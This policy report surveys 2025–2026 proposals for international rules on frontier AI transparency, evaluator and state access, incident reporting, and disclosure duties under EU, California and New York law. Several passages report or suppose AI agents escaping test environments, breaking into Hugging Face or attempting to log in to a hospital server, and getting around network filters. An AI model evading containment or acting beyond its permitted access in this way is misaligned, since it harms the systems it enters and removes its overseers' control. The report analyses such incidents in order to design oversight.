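# International principles on transparency and access to frontier AI models, and the record of earlier AI agreements

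## The problem that shared principles are meant to solve

International principles on frontier AI are common rules, mostly non-binding so far, on what the developers of the most capable AI models should disclose and whom they should let examine those models. Governments, companies and scientists have each put forward versions, and calls for such principles increased in 2026 after AI agents (programs that act with little human supervision) got into computer systems outside the tests they were running in. The problem these principles are meant to solve existed before those incidents. A few companies, mostly in two countries, build models that people use almost everywhere, and those companies hold most of the information that anyone else would need to judge the models.

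### What a frontier model is, and who builds one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need a marker they can measure, which can be training compute (the computing power used to train the model), the developer's revenue, or the model's performance in tests. The European Union's AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as posing "systemic risks". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, considers training compute a useful proxy because it correlates with performance on benchmarks. The proxy is imperfect because developers now also improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer. *International AI Safety Report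 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that this may undermine thresholds that count only training compute.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says that "a handful" of developers are behind the most powerful systems. Epoch also keeps a database of "notable" models, a wider group that it picks by hand for technical advances, historical significance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025. American institutions had a part in 50 of them, Chinese institutions in 30, South Korean institutions in 5, and institutions in France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong in one each. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. A count of models understates the concentration because it gives a small research model the same weight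 as a very large one. When the writer Dror Poleg added up estimated training compute from the same database, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

Few developers can afford to train a leading model, which takes hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Scientists who would like to check a developer's claims by repeating the work can't afford to do so. Hospitals, banks and schools in many countries build on the same few models, so one fault can appear in all of them at once.

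### What the developer knows and others do not

A developer knows what data it trained a model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Everyone else has only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Transparency here means that a developer discloses facts about a model and its tests, safeguards and incidents to the public or to an authority.

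*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls transparency a "nebulous concept" and breaks it down into 100 yes-or-no indicators, applied to 13 companies. The average score was 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies that had never taken part. But some of the decline is real, because certain companies stopped publishing information they had published before. Stanford HAI also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their largest models, the size of the training data or the length of training.

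Companies publish test results, often a great many, but Wan and colleagues found too little detail on method for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. This matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill being tested.

Some of this silence is justified. Bengio and colleagues list intellectual property, competitive position and model security as reasons for it, but add that it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a secret is justified or merely convenient, which is a large part of why disclosure rules are hard to draft.

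The gap is widest for models that companies use internally but have not released. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them; a legal power to demand information is of little use to officials who don't know there is anything to ask about. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, raises the extreme possibility that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Nobody has documented such a case. California and New York have begun to narrow the gap with laws that require large developers to file quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but these filings are confidential, so foreign governments learn nothing from them unless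 someone passes them on.

The companies' own promises also reflect the imbalance between governments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers agreed to share information with the public and more detail with trusted actors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists the developers' home governments among these trusted actors. Under those terms, the US government could learn a good deal about an American model that the Kenyan and Indonesian governments could not, no matter how many Kenyans and Indonesians use it.

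### Two demands in the word "access"

In the debate, "access" refers to two different demands. Evaluator access means that outsiders, including academic researchers, have the permission and technical means to examine a model or a developer's practices. State access means that a country can test or use a model that is developed or restricted in another country. A text can fully meet one of these demands without addressing the other.

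Suppose that a company in country A trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and keeps it off the open market for that reason. An international principle obliges developers to let qualified independent evaluators test such models before release. The company invites a laboratory in its own country, which tests the model for three weeks and writes a report. This satisfies the principle in full, but country B's cybersecurity agency still cannot run the model on the software of its own power grid and has to rely on the laboratory's results. In the reverse case, country B gets state access by buying the right to use the model as an online service, but the contract forbids it to publish test results and no independent evaluator has examined the model.

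The same split appears in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland launched with Norway's prime minister. It asks for "sufficient access" for evaluators, but for countries it asks only for access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, not to the models themselves.

Governments have reason to care about the difference. The United States briefly imposed export controls that blocked foreign access to models from the American developer Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has criticised the company for keeping its most powerful models from China. According to Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized countries must either adopt foreign models and accept that the states controlling them may withhold the best ones,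 or limit adoption and risk falling behind. Wider access can also affect safety in opposite ways. Adding evaluators usually improves the chances of catching a problem, but giving more governments a working copy of a dangerous model creates more places from which it could leak or do harm. If negotiators write only "access", both sides may sign without resolving their disagreement.

### Why one country's rule may fall short, and a common rule too

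A national rule applies only within one country, but an AI model can affect people in others. China requires developers to register generative models with the government and pass a safety assessment before public release, according to Brian Tse, head of the consultancy Concordia AI, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Such a rule can protect users of a model released in China, but it does little about a model offered only elsewhere, even if someone uses that model to attack Chinese computers.

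Developers can also choose where to release their models and where to base themselves. If one country asks for much more than its neighbours, a company can launch there last or not at all. The strict country then goes without the product but is still exposed to its misuse from abroad. Bengio and colleagues add that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries are not taking comparable ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of this "race to the bottom on AI safety" in September 2026, in remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

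Separate national testing also duplicates work. If five governments each want to know whether a model helps with biological weapons, and each prescribes its own procedure, the developer must answer the same question five times, which ties up scarce specialists for weeks. A company delayed by testing can lose customers, possibly to a less careful competitor. Mutual recognition of tests would spare governments and developers much of this duplication and delay, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as a sound test.

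A common rule is not good by default, because international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to try out different rules, and can take years of talks between countries that want different things. Bengio and colleagues leave open where it is needed at all. Models improve from month to month, so a threshold that negotiators settle on in the first year may cover the wrong models by the time the text takes effect. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which harm may come first if governments wait for firm evidence, but acting on thin evidence can entrench a measure that does not work. An international rule is harder to correct than a national one because dozens of governments must reopen it together.

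Agreements broad enough for everyone to sign also tend to require little. In September 2026 all members of the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines that favour existing sector rules and discourage new AI regulators. The United States, as host, wanted light regulation from the start, so the endorsement is poor evidence that bargaining weakened a stronger text and better evidence of what all members will accept. A modest common standard can also do harm, because developers may treat it as the most they need to do when its drafters meant it as a minimum. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises this risk even though it proposes fuller disclosure.

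### The ladder of instruments

The legal weight of a sentence such as "developers shall report serious incidents" depends on the kind of text drafters put it in. The table lists these kinds of text roughly from the weakest legal force to the strongest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard (an agreed method, for example for testing a model) | Nobody by itself; firms must follow it only where a law or contract requires it | Loss of the certificate or contract that depends on it |
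| Company pledge | The company, by its own word | Bad publicity; in some countries a consumer-protection case if the promise misled buyers |
| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it, politically and not legally | Criticism from other governments and the press |
| Code attached to a law | Companies that sign the code; the law behind it also binds those that do not | The regulator can investigate and penalise under the law |
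| Treaty | The states that ratify it; companies usually only through national law | Legal responsibility towards the other parties, and any remedy the treaty provides |

A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically but that creates no legal duty. Declarations, pledges and standards are all soft law, meaning non-binding principles, codes and standards intended to guide conduct. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls between soft law and binding law, because a developer may choose not to sign it but the duties in the AI Act apply either way.

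Agreements with more legal force do not always have more practical effect. A technical standard that a large customer writes into its contracts may change a developer's behaviour faster than a treaty that the developer's home country never ratifies. Most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, so most of the record concerns measures with little or no legal force.

### Four tests of an agreement

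Almost every country and organisation already endorses some set of AI principles. Participants in the discussions that ITU summarised regarded these principles as aspirational until somebody builds the tools to apply them and the institutions to monitor compliance. Whether a new text improves on them depends on four things.

The number of signatories matters less than whether they include the countries and companies that build frontier models. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call when it appeared, but the list in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) includes neither the United States nor China.

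The precision of the duty also matters. A precise duty names the actor, the act and the deadline, so that two honest readers would agree on whether a developer had met it. According to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*, the Carolina Principles ask governments to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate", and it is hard to think of a policy that would clearly break that promise.

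Principles also need to settle who checks compliance. Signatories may report on themselves, or an outside body may check them, in which case it needs the right to see the evidence and staff who can understand it. The choice matters because of the information gap described above. A regulator that relies on a developer's summary sees only what the developer included.

The last test, whether conduct changed, is the most important and the hardest to apply. It requires comparing what signatories do now with what they did before, and preferably with what similar companies or countries that did not sign do. Even then, the answer can be unclear. Wan and colleagues found that developers that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher on transparency than those that had not. The code may have made them more open, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

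## What governments, companies and scientists have proposed

As of December 2026, anyone drafting principles on frontier AI can draw on at least seven non-binding proposals made since September 2025. Most sponsors want developers to tell the public more, let outsiders test models and report serious incidents. They disagree about who should run a common system and whether anyone should have the power to punish companies that ignore it.

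### Two calls that governments have signed

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. In the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, the signatories make three demands:

1. Companies should develop "transparent safety protocols". These must include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and qualified evaluators must have "sufficient access to assess risks".
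2. Governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards" and strengthen transparency, which includes "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
3. UN member states should build on the mechanisms that exist and "explore creating an international institution". It should be able to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

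A drafter would have to settle much that this wording leaves open. Only a legislature or a regulator can make testing "mandatory" for a company, and the demand addressed to governments does not mention a law on testing. The signatories also do not specify how much access is sufficient, which incidents are serious, who shares the reports with whom, or which capabilities would bring the states together. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, points out that they do not ask for a slowdown in AI development.

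The 22 names on the published list come from 20 states and the European Commission, and the list remains open to other leaders. France is not on the list of 21 September, although some press reports have counted it among the signatories. This may be because the Commission's president signed, but her signature does not commit each EU member state. The list includes only one country from Stanford HAI's count of notable models, Canada, and omits the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom.

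Most of the signatories use frontier models without producing them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave such a country's reason for joining: the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. But the signatories have little direct power over the leading developers except as customers and regulators of their own markets.

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened a different group that included companies. About 50 people met in Paris and by video link on 9 November, including heads of government, the US Treasury secretary, researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of its clauses.

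Under the Paris Call, developers of advanced models promise to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, to build ways to interrupt a system's operation, and to strengthen their internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. They also promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

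In their joint commitments, governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control over AI systems. They intend to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing bodies work together. They will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standardised formats and collect them in a public repository.

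The repository is probably the most useful new idea in the text. Readers mostly can't compare one developer's model with another's at present, but a standard format would let them, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* explains. The repository's value depends on who decides what is sensitive, because if each developer decides for itself, the repository may hold little beyond what developers would have published anyway.

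The list of signatories has been growing, and accounts of it differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the names released by the Canadian prime minister's office: the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Global News adds Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on that list. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

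Google and Meta, two of the largest American developers, had not signed the declaration when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Neither had the US and Chinese governments, although the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting. This is hard to reconcile with Macron's claim of commitments "from everyone", made in a post that NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) reproduces.

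### A UN framework within a year

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is largely about funding. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

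Secretary-General António Guterres made the other request, asking member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Reports of the deadline vary. In dpa-AFX's account he called on states to "begin discussions", which a government could do just by attending a meeting. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which relies on the news agency AFP, quotes him as asking them to develop the framework within the next year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the follow-up depends on his successor, whom he says he will advise to give the matter special attention.

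The organisers did not seek a treaty or binding rules at Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. Guterres said he did not assume that one model would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, so that people in one country could understand a test report from another. He also asked for openness about "near misses" as well as serious incidents, which neither the Call for Control nor the reported clauses of the Paris Call mention.

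The most detailed plan for such a framework, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), predates the summit. Camelli and de Mooij wrote it at New York University with funding from Norway, which later became one of the two sponsors of the Call for Control. They propose a Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes. The annex on frontier models would contain a common testing framework, shared risk categories, thresholds above which developers must disclose information, and baseline transparency requirements. The annex on regulation would set minimum standards for documentation and disclosure and offer templates for the mutual recognition of tests. The other four cover information integrity, access to AI infrastructure, the use of AI by public authorities, and the design of international institutions.

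Camelli and de Mooij argue for annexes because, they say, progress in climate policy, migration and health came only when governments gathered scattered initiatives into one agreement. Annexes also allow a drafter to finish the part on testing while governments are still arguing about elections or computing power. But Camelli and de Mooij designed the Roadmap for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual two-day meeting whose format excludes negotiation. Governments can discuss the annexes there but would have to negotiate and adopt them somewhere else.

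### Prohibitions, containment and a registry

Many scientists want rules that go beyond disclosure. In *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack. The campaign does not endorse any particular red line and would leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

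The signatories come from both sides of the US–Chinese rivalry. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, while the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed as organisations. The organisers take this shared support as a sign that red lines are feasible, because even rival states want to avoid a disaster that would hit them both.

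The timetable was too optimistic. A little over five weeks before the deadline, the UN was holding a summit that did not aim at binding rules. The appeal also does not provide for the testing that its red lines depend on. A ban on releasing an agent that can disrupt a power grid means little until someone has tested what the agent can do, and the tester needs access to the model before release. Anyone drafting red lines would therefore need clauses on disclosure and evaluation first.

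About 400 scientists made a narrower request in an October 2026 letter. They asked for a registry of AI incidents and standards for containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the computing environment where its developer runs or tests it. Containment standards would address a gap in the Call for Control. The Straits Times reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software, had escaped from one of OpenAI's test environments. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented this, because the harm arose from a test. More testing of dangerous abilities creates more opportunities for escape, so a clause that requires tests should come with one on the conditions under which evaluators run them.

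A registry would serve a different purpose, letting developers and authorities learn from failures elsewhere. If one company finds that its agents can get around a common type of network filter, other companies using that filter should know within days. The proposals for shared reporting don't yet specify whether entries would be open to the public, to governments and competing developers, or to governments alone.

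### What the companies have asked for

The companies' proposals of June 2026 are in some respects bolder than the governments'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic had said a week earlier that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible. Both companies gave the reason that AI systems are beginning to do AI research, which could make progress too fast for safety work and society to keep up. Three months later, the governments behind the Call for Control proposed an institution to convene states but did not mention a slowdown.

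Company leaders joined heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June and put forward a more modest idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States, in close cooperation with "the international democratic community". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Altman told them not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), the source of these quotations, also points out that a company selling one product worldwide has a commercial interest in meeting one set of rules rather than many.

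Despite that interest, Brookings recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part in the process and the resulting standards are enforceable. Without these changes, Brookings argues, companies would agree on technical matters, such as how AI agents communicate with one another, and governments could appear to be doing something. Brookings also wants standards for conduct, including audits of companies' behavior and rules on access to the computing power and models that smaller firms depend on.

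Brookings offers as a model the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. These standards are not a treaty, but a country that falls short may be blacklisted, which damages its standing in financial markets. Brookings' other example is the Basel Committee, which writes rules on bank capital that national regulators enforce. Brookings credits G7 leaders with creating the committee after the 2008 financial crisis, but it dates from 1974, and only its third set of rules, Basel III, followed the crisis. In both cases, a non-binding standard became effective because someone else controlled something that banks or countries needed.

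It is less clear what that thing would be for AI developers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron suggested access to markets, arguing that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call to get it. From a market as large as the EU's, this could be a serious threat, but carrying it out would take domestic law, and a country that depends on a foreign model might hurt itself more than the developer by excluding that model. The comparison with money laundering is also limited because the United States, which has the world's largest financial markets, helped to found the task force but has signed neither of the two AI calls.

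The companies also want different things. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier models, and OpenAI published its own proposals on safety and security. That month, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown and said that every AI company has to make sure its own technology is safe, according to AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

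### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals on the five matters a drafter must settle. It leaves out the scientists' October letter, whose two requests cover only containment and incidents.

| Proposal | Disclosure | Evaluator access | Incident reporting | Institution | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Transparent safety protocols | "Sufficient access" for qualified evaluators; testing before deployment | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Explore a new one that sets standards and enables verification | Declaration |
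| Paris Call, November 2026 | Capabilities, limitations and known risks; non-sensitive test results in a public repository | Evaluation by qualified independent experts | Early warnings and notification of serious incidents | Use the existing network of testing bodies; study a new mechanism | Declaration that companies also signed |
| Guterres's request at Bridgetown, November 2026 | Comparable assessments in common terms | Help for countries to test AI in local conditions | Serious incidents and near misses | Independent oversight, form left open | Appeal for a non-binding framework |
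| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No clause in the appeal | No clause in the appeal | No clause in the appeal | Left to negotiators | Appeal for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap, January 2026 | Thresholds for disclosure and minimum documentation | Common testing framework | No annex of its own | Choice of a council, an inter-agency mechanism or an observatory | Proposal for annexes that governments would negotiate |
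| Company proposals, June 2026 | Left to common standards | Left to common standards | Left to common standards | A body able to slow development (OpenAI); a US-led standards body (Hassabis) | Proposals only |

The Paris Call is the best starting point on disclosure because it names three things that a developer must tell the public. "Transparent safety protocols" could mean anything from a full account of a company's tests to a web page stating its intentions. Camelli and de Mooij add a threshold, which the Paris clauses as reported do not specify. Every drafter will need one, because a rule that applied to all models would overload small developers with paperwork.

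The Call for Control is stronger on the timing of evaluation because it requires tests before a model goes into use. The Paris Call's advantage is that the developers themselves signed it. A new text could combine the Call for Control's timing with the Paris Call's list of risks. Neither document specifies who chooses the evaluator or who pays.

The proposals differ on which incidents should be reported. Suppose an agent gets out of a test environment and tries but fails to log in to a hospital's server. Nobody is hurt, and the developer notices an hour later. Under the Call for Control, the developer's government would have to decide whether this was a "serious safety incident", and could honestly decide that it was not. The Paris signatories included possible losses of control in their notification clause, so the escape alone might require notification. Under Guterres's wording, the event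 plainly counts as a near miss. Broader wording produces more reports, many of them trivial, but even a harmless escape shows a weakness that may matter later.

The proposals for an institution are the hardest to combine. Hassabis's American-led body would probably be faster to set up and closer to the companies that have the expertise, but China would have no reason to accept its standards. A UN body could include every country, but it would need the agreement of governments that reject the idea. OpenAI's organisation would need more power than either, because it could hardly slow development without a way to check what each developer is training.

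### The case against a new common standard

The US government's objection is partly about sovereignty. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He had earlier called the threat that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax". Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have made a more practical objection. They argue that governments should regulate actual harms through the rules that already exist for each sector. The G20's Carolina Principles rest on the same idea. A medical regulator knows more about diagnosis than a new AI agency would, and it already has the legal power to take a dangerous product off the market.

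Supporters of common rules reply that the risks that concern them cross sectors and national borders. Guterres said in September that national action is essential but that coordination is "also indispensable" to avoid a race to the bottom. He added that people who build the technology are warning that it is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of the risks.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the reply on one point, because the agents were in a test and no medical, financial or transport regulator was responsible for them. But sector rules still make sense for most uses of AI, and the objection is a good reason to keep new principles narrow. A text that covered only frontier models, and only what happens before release and during testing, would take little authority away from existing regulators, though it would not satisfy someone who rejects international rules on principle.

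Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, told a news agency in remarks carried by cash.ch that politicians misunderstand the problem. He said society is losing control over the companies that make the technology, rather than over the technology itself. He objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and that the companies can carry on in the meantime. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. In his view, the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

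The experience with the Red Lines deadline supports Spielkamp's point about time. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a related criticism of the Paris Call. He told Global News that he had nothing against its content, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

Proponents answer that the two approaches are compatible. The Call for Control does not prevent prosecutors from opening cases now, and the Paris signatories want clearer rules on liability. Enforcement also depends on evidence, and under present rules the developer holds most of it. Mandatory incident reports would help prosecutors as much as safety researchers. A country such as Barbados can also achieve little by threatening to fine a company that has no office or assets there. Still, a government that signs a declaration but does not enforce its own laws strengthens AlgorithmWatch's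 case.

In September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked countries of the Global South to use the platforms they have so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reports. He also wanted them to share AI tools they had developed. A government whose citizens lack computing power, data in their own languages and trained staff may think an agreement about catastrophic risk deals with other countries' problems. India is not on the list of the Call for Control.

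The sponsors of that call tried to address this concern by writing that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and Kenya and South Africa signed. Guterres went further in Bridgetown and insisted that poorer countries must help to shape international decisions, according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. A common duty to report incidents is also of little use to a government that has nobody to read the reports. Figures that Gill presented in Bridgetown show that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six.

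The reply to Jaishankar is sound, but there is little money to act on it. The UN supports 27 centres of excellence for AI capacity-building, and Guterres has proposed a global fund. Member states created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a forum for all of them, but gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget.

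## What developers would have to disclose

A developer could cover the Paris Call's "capabilities, limitations and known risks" in one page or a thousand, so a drafter has to specify which facts developers must disclose and to whom. Legislators have already specified much of this. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

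The two state laws are nearly identical. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's lawmakers replaced much of their own bill with California's wording. The similarity shows that New York could accept California's rule, which is weaker evidence than if the two legislatures had arrived at the same rule separately.

Both laws concentrate on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

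### From the model's name to its internal use

The simplest item is the identity of the model and its developer. A test result means little unless the reader knows which version was tested and what tools it had. Libnanews makes this point in an article on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's call for independent evaluation before release, noting that a model that only produces text can do less than a software agent. Everyone who uses or tests a model needs these facts, and developers have little reason to hide them after launch. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way to contact them, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The bill text from the New York State Senate also requires large developers to register, naming their main owners and three contact people.

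Training compute and training data are harder cases for disclosure. An authority needs the compute figure to know whether a rule applies. In a 2024 brief for the G20's think-tank group, T20 Brasil lists people who need to know about the data: users who want to judge a model's biases, privacy regulators, and owners of text and images. Owners in the Global South have fewer ways to find out whether a developer has used their material, or to get paid for it.

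Developers have real reasons to keep details of compute and training data secret. A rival could compare an exact compute figure with a model's test scores to work out how efficiently the company trains. Rivals could also use a list of data sources to decide what to license, and copyright lawyers may use it to identify developers to sue. Publishing compute in bands, such as "between 10^25 and 10^26 operations", would largely address the first concern. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of training content. They must also give compute figures and fuller details of the data on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising these models. Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code's Model Documentation Form, where developers can record this information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to disclose compute or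 training data.

Companies that build on a model, foreign governments and researchers all need the results of capability tests, but some details should stay confidential. A full account of a biological-weapons test could help someone build such a weapon, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which spoils the test. The EU therefore gives regulators more detail than the public. Developers that sign its Code of Practice give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers risks, model behaviour, safeguards and external evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The public may get a summary. In California and New York, large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer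 in these states that used no outside evaluators complies by saying so, whereas a signatory of the Code would have to justify the omission to the AI Office.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with an attack or acting outside its limits. A hospital or bank choosing a model needs to know what kinds of safeguards it has and how well they held up in tests. More detail, such as the exact rules of a filter, would help an attacker, so developers should give the public an outline and give the rest to an authority. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows signatories to remove from their public summaries anything that would make a safeguard less effective.

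A safety framework is the developer's written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It should be public because a company that keeps it private can change the standard after seeing the test results. Both state laws require large developers to publish the framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under the Code, developers send the framework to the AI Office but have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, which neither state law requires. That estimate is commercially sensitive, but it is very useful to a regulator that has to hire specialists before such a model arrives.

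Disclosures about internal use before release should go to an authority, because a public notice that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at breaking into computers would show thieves what to steal. The state laws require quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, though California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and New York allows one if the state's office agrees. Because of the word "any", a developer that has made no assessment can argue that it has nothing to send, although its published framework must describe how it assesses such risks. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A developer that keeps a model in-house for a year could therefore send California four summaries without having to send Brussels a Model Report.

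### Where the existing rules overlap

The table sets out the duties and suggests who should receive each item under an international standard.

| Item | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Suggested recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Documentation for the AI Office and for firms building on the model | Public | Public |
| Training compute | AI Office, on request | No figure required | Authority, with a band for the public |
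| Training data | Public summary; more for the AI Office on request | Not required | Public summary |
| Capability and risk tests | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public summary by large developers | Public summary, full report to an authority |
| Safeguards | Same as for tests | Public description within the framework | Public outline, details to an authority |
| Safety framework | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Public | Public |
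| Internal use | Continuous assessment; no regular report before release | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Authority |
| Serious incidents | AI Office and national authorities | State authority | Authority, with a later public digest |

All three sets of rules require developers to have a written safety framework, report on their risk tests by the time of release, cover the risks of internal use in their procedures, and tell an authority about serious incidents. A large American developer that sells in Europe already has these duties, so it would lose little by accepting them in an international text. The text would have a greater effect on developers active in neither market.

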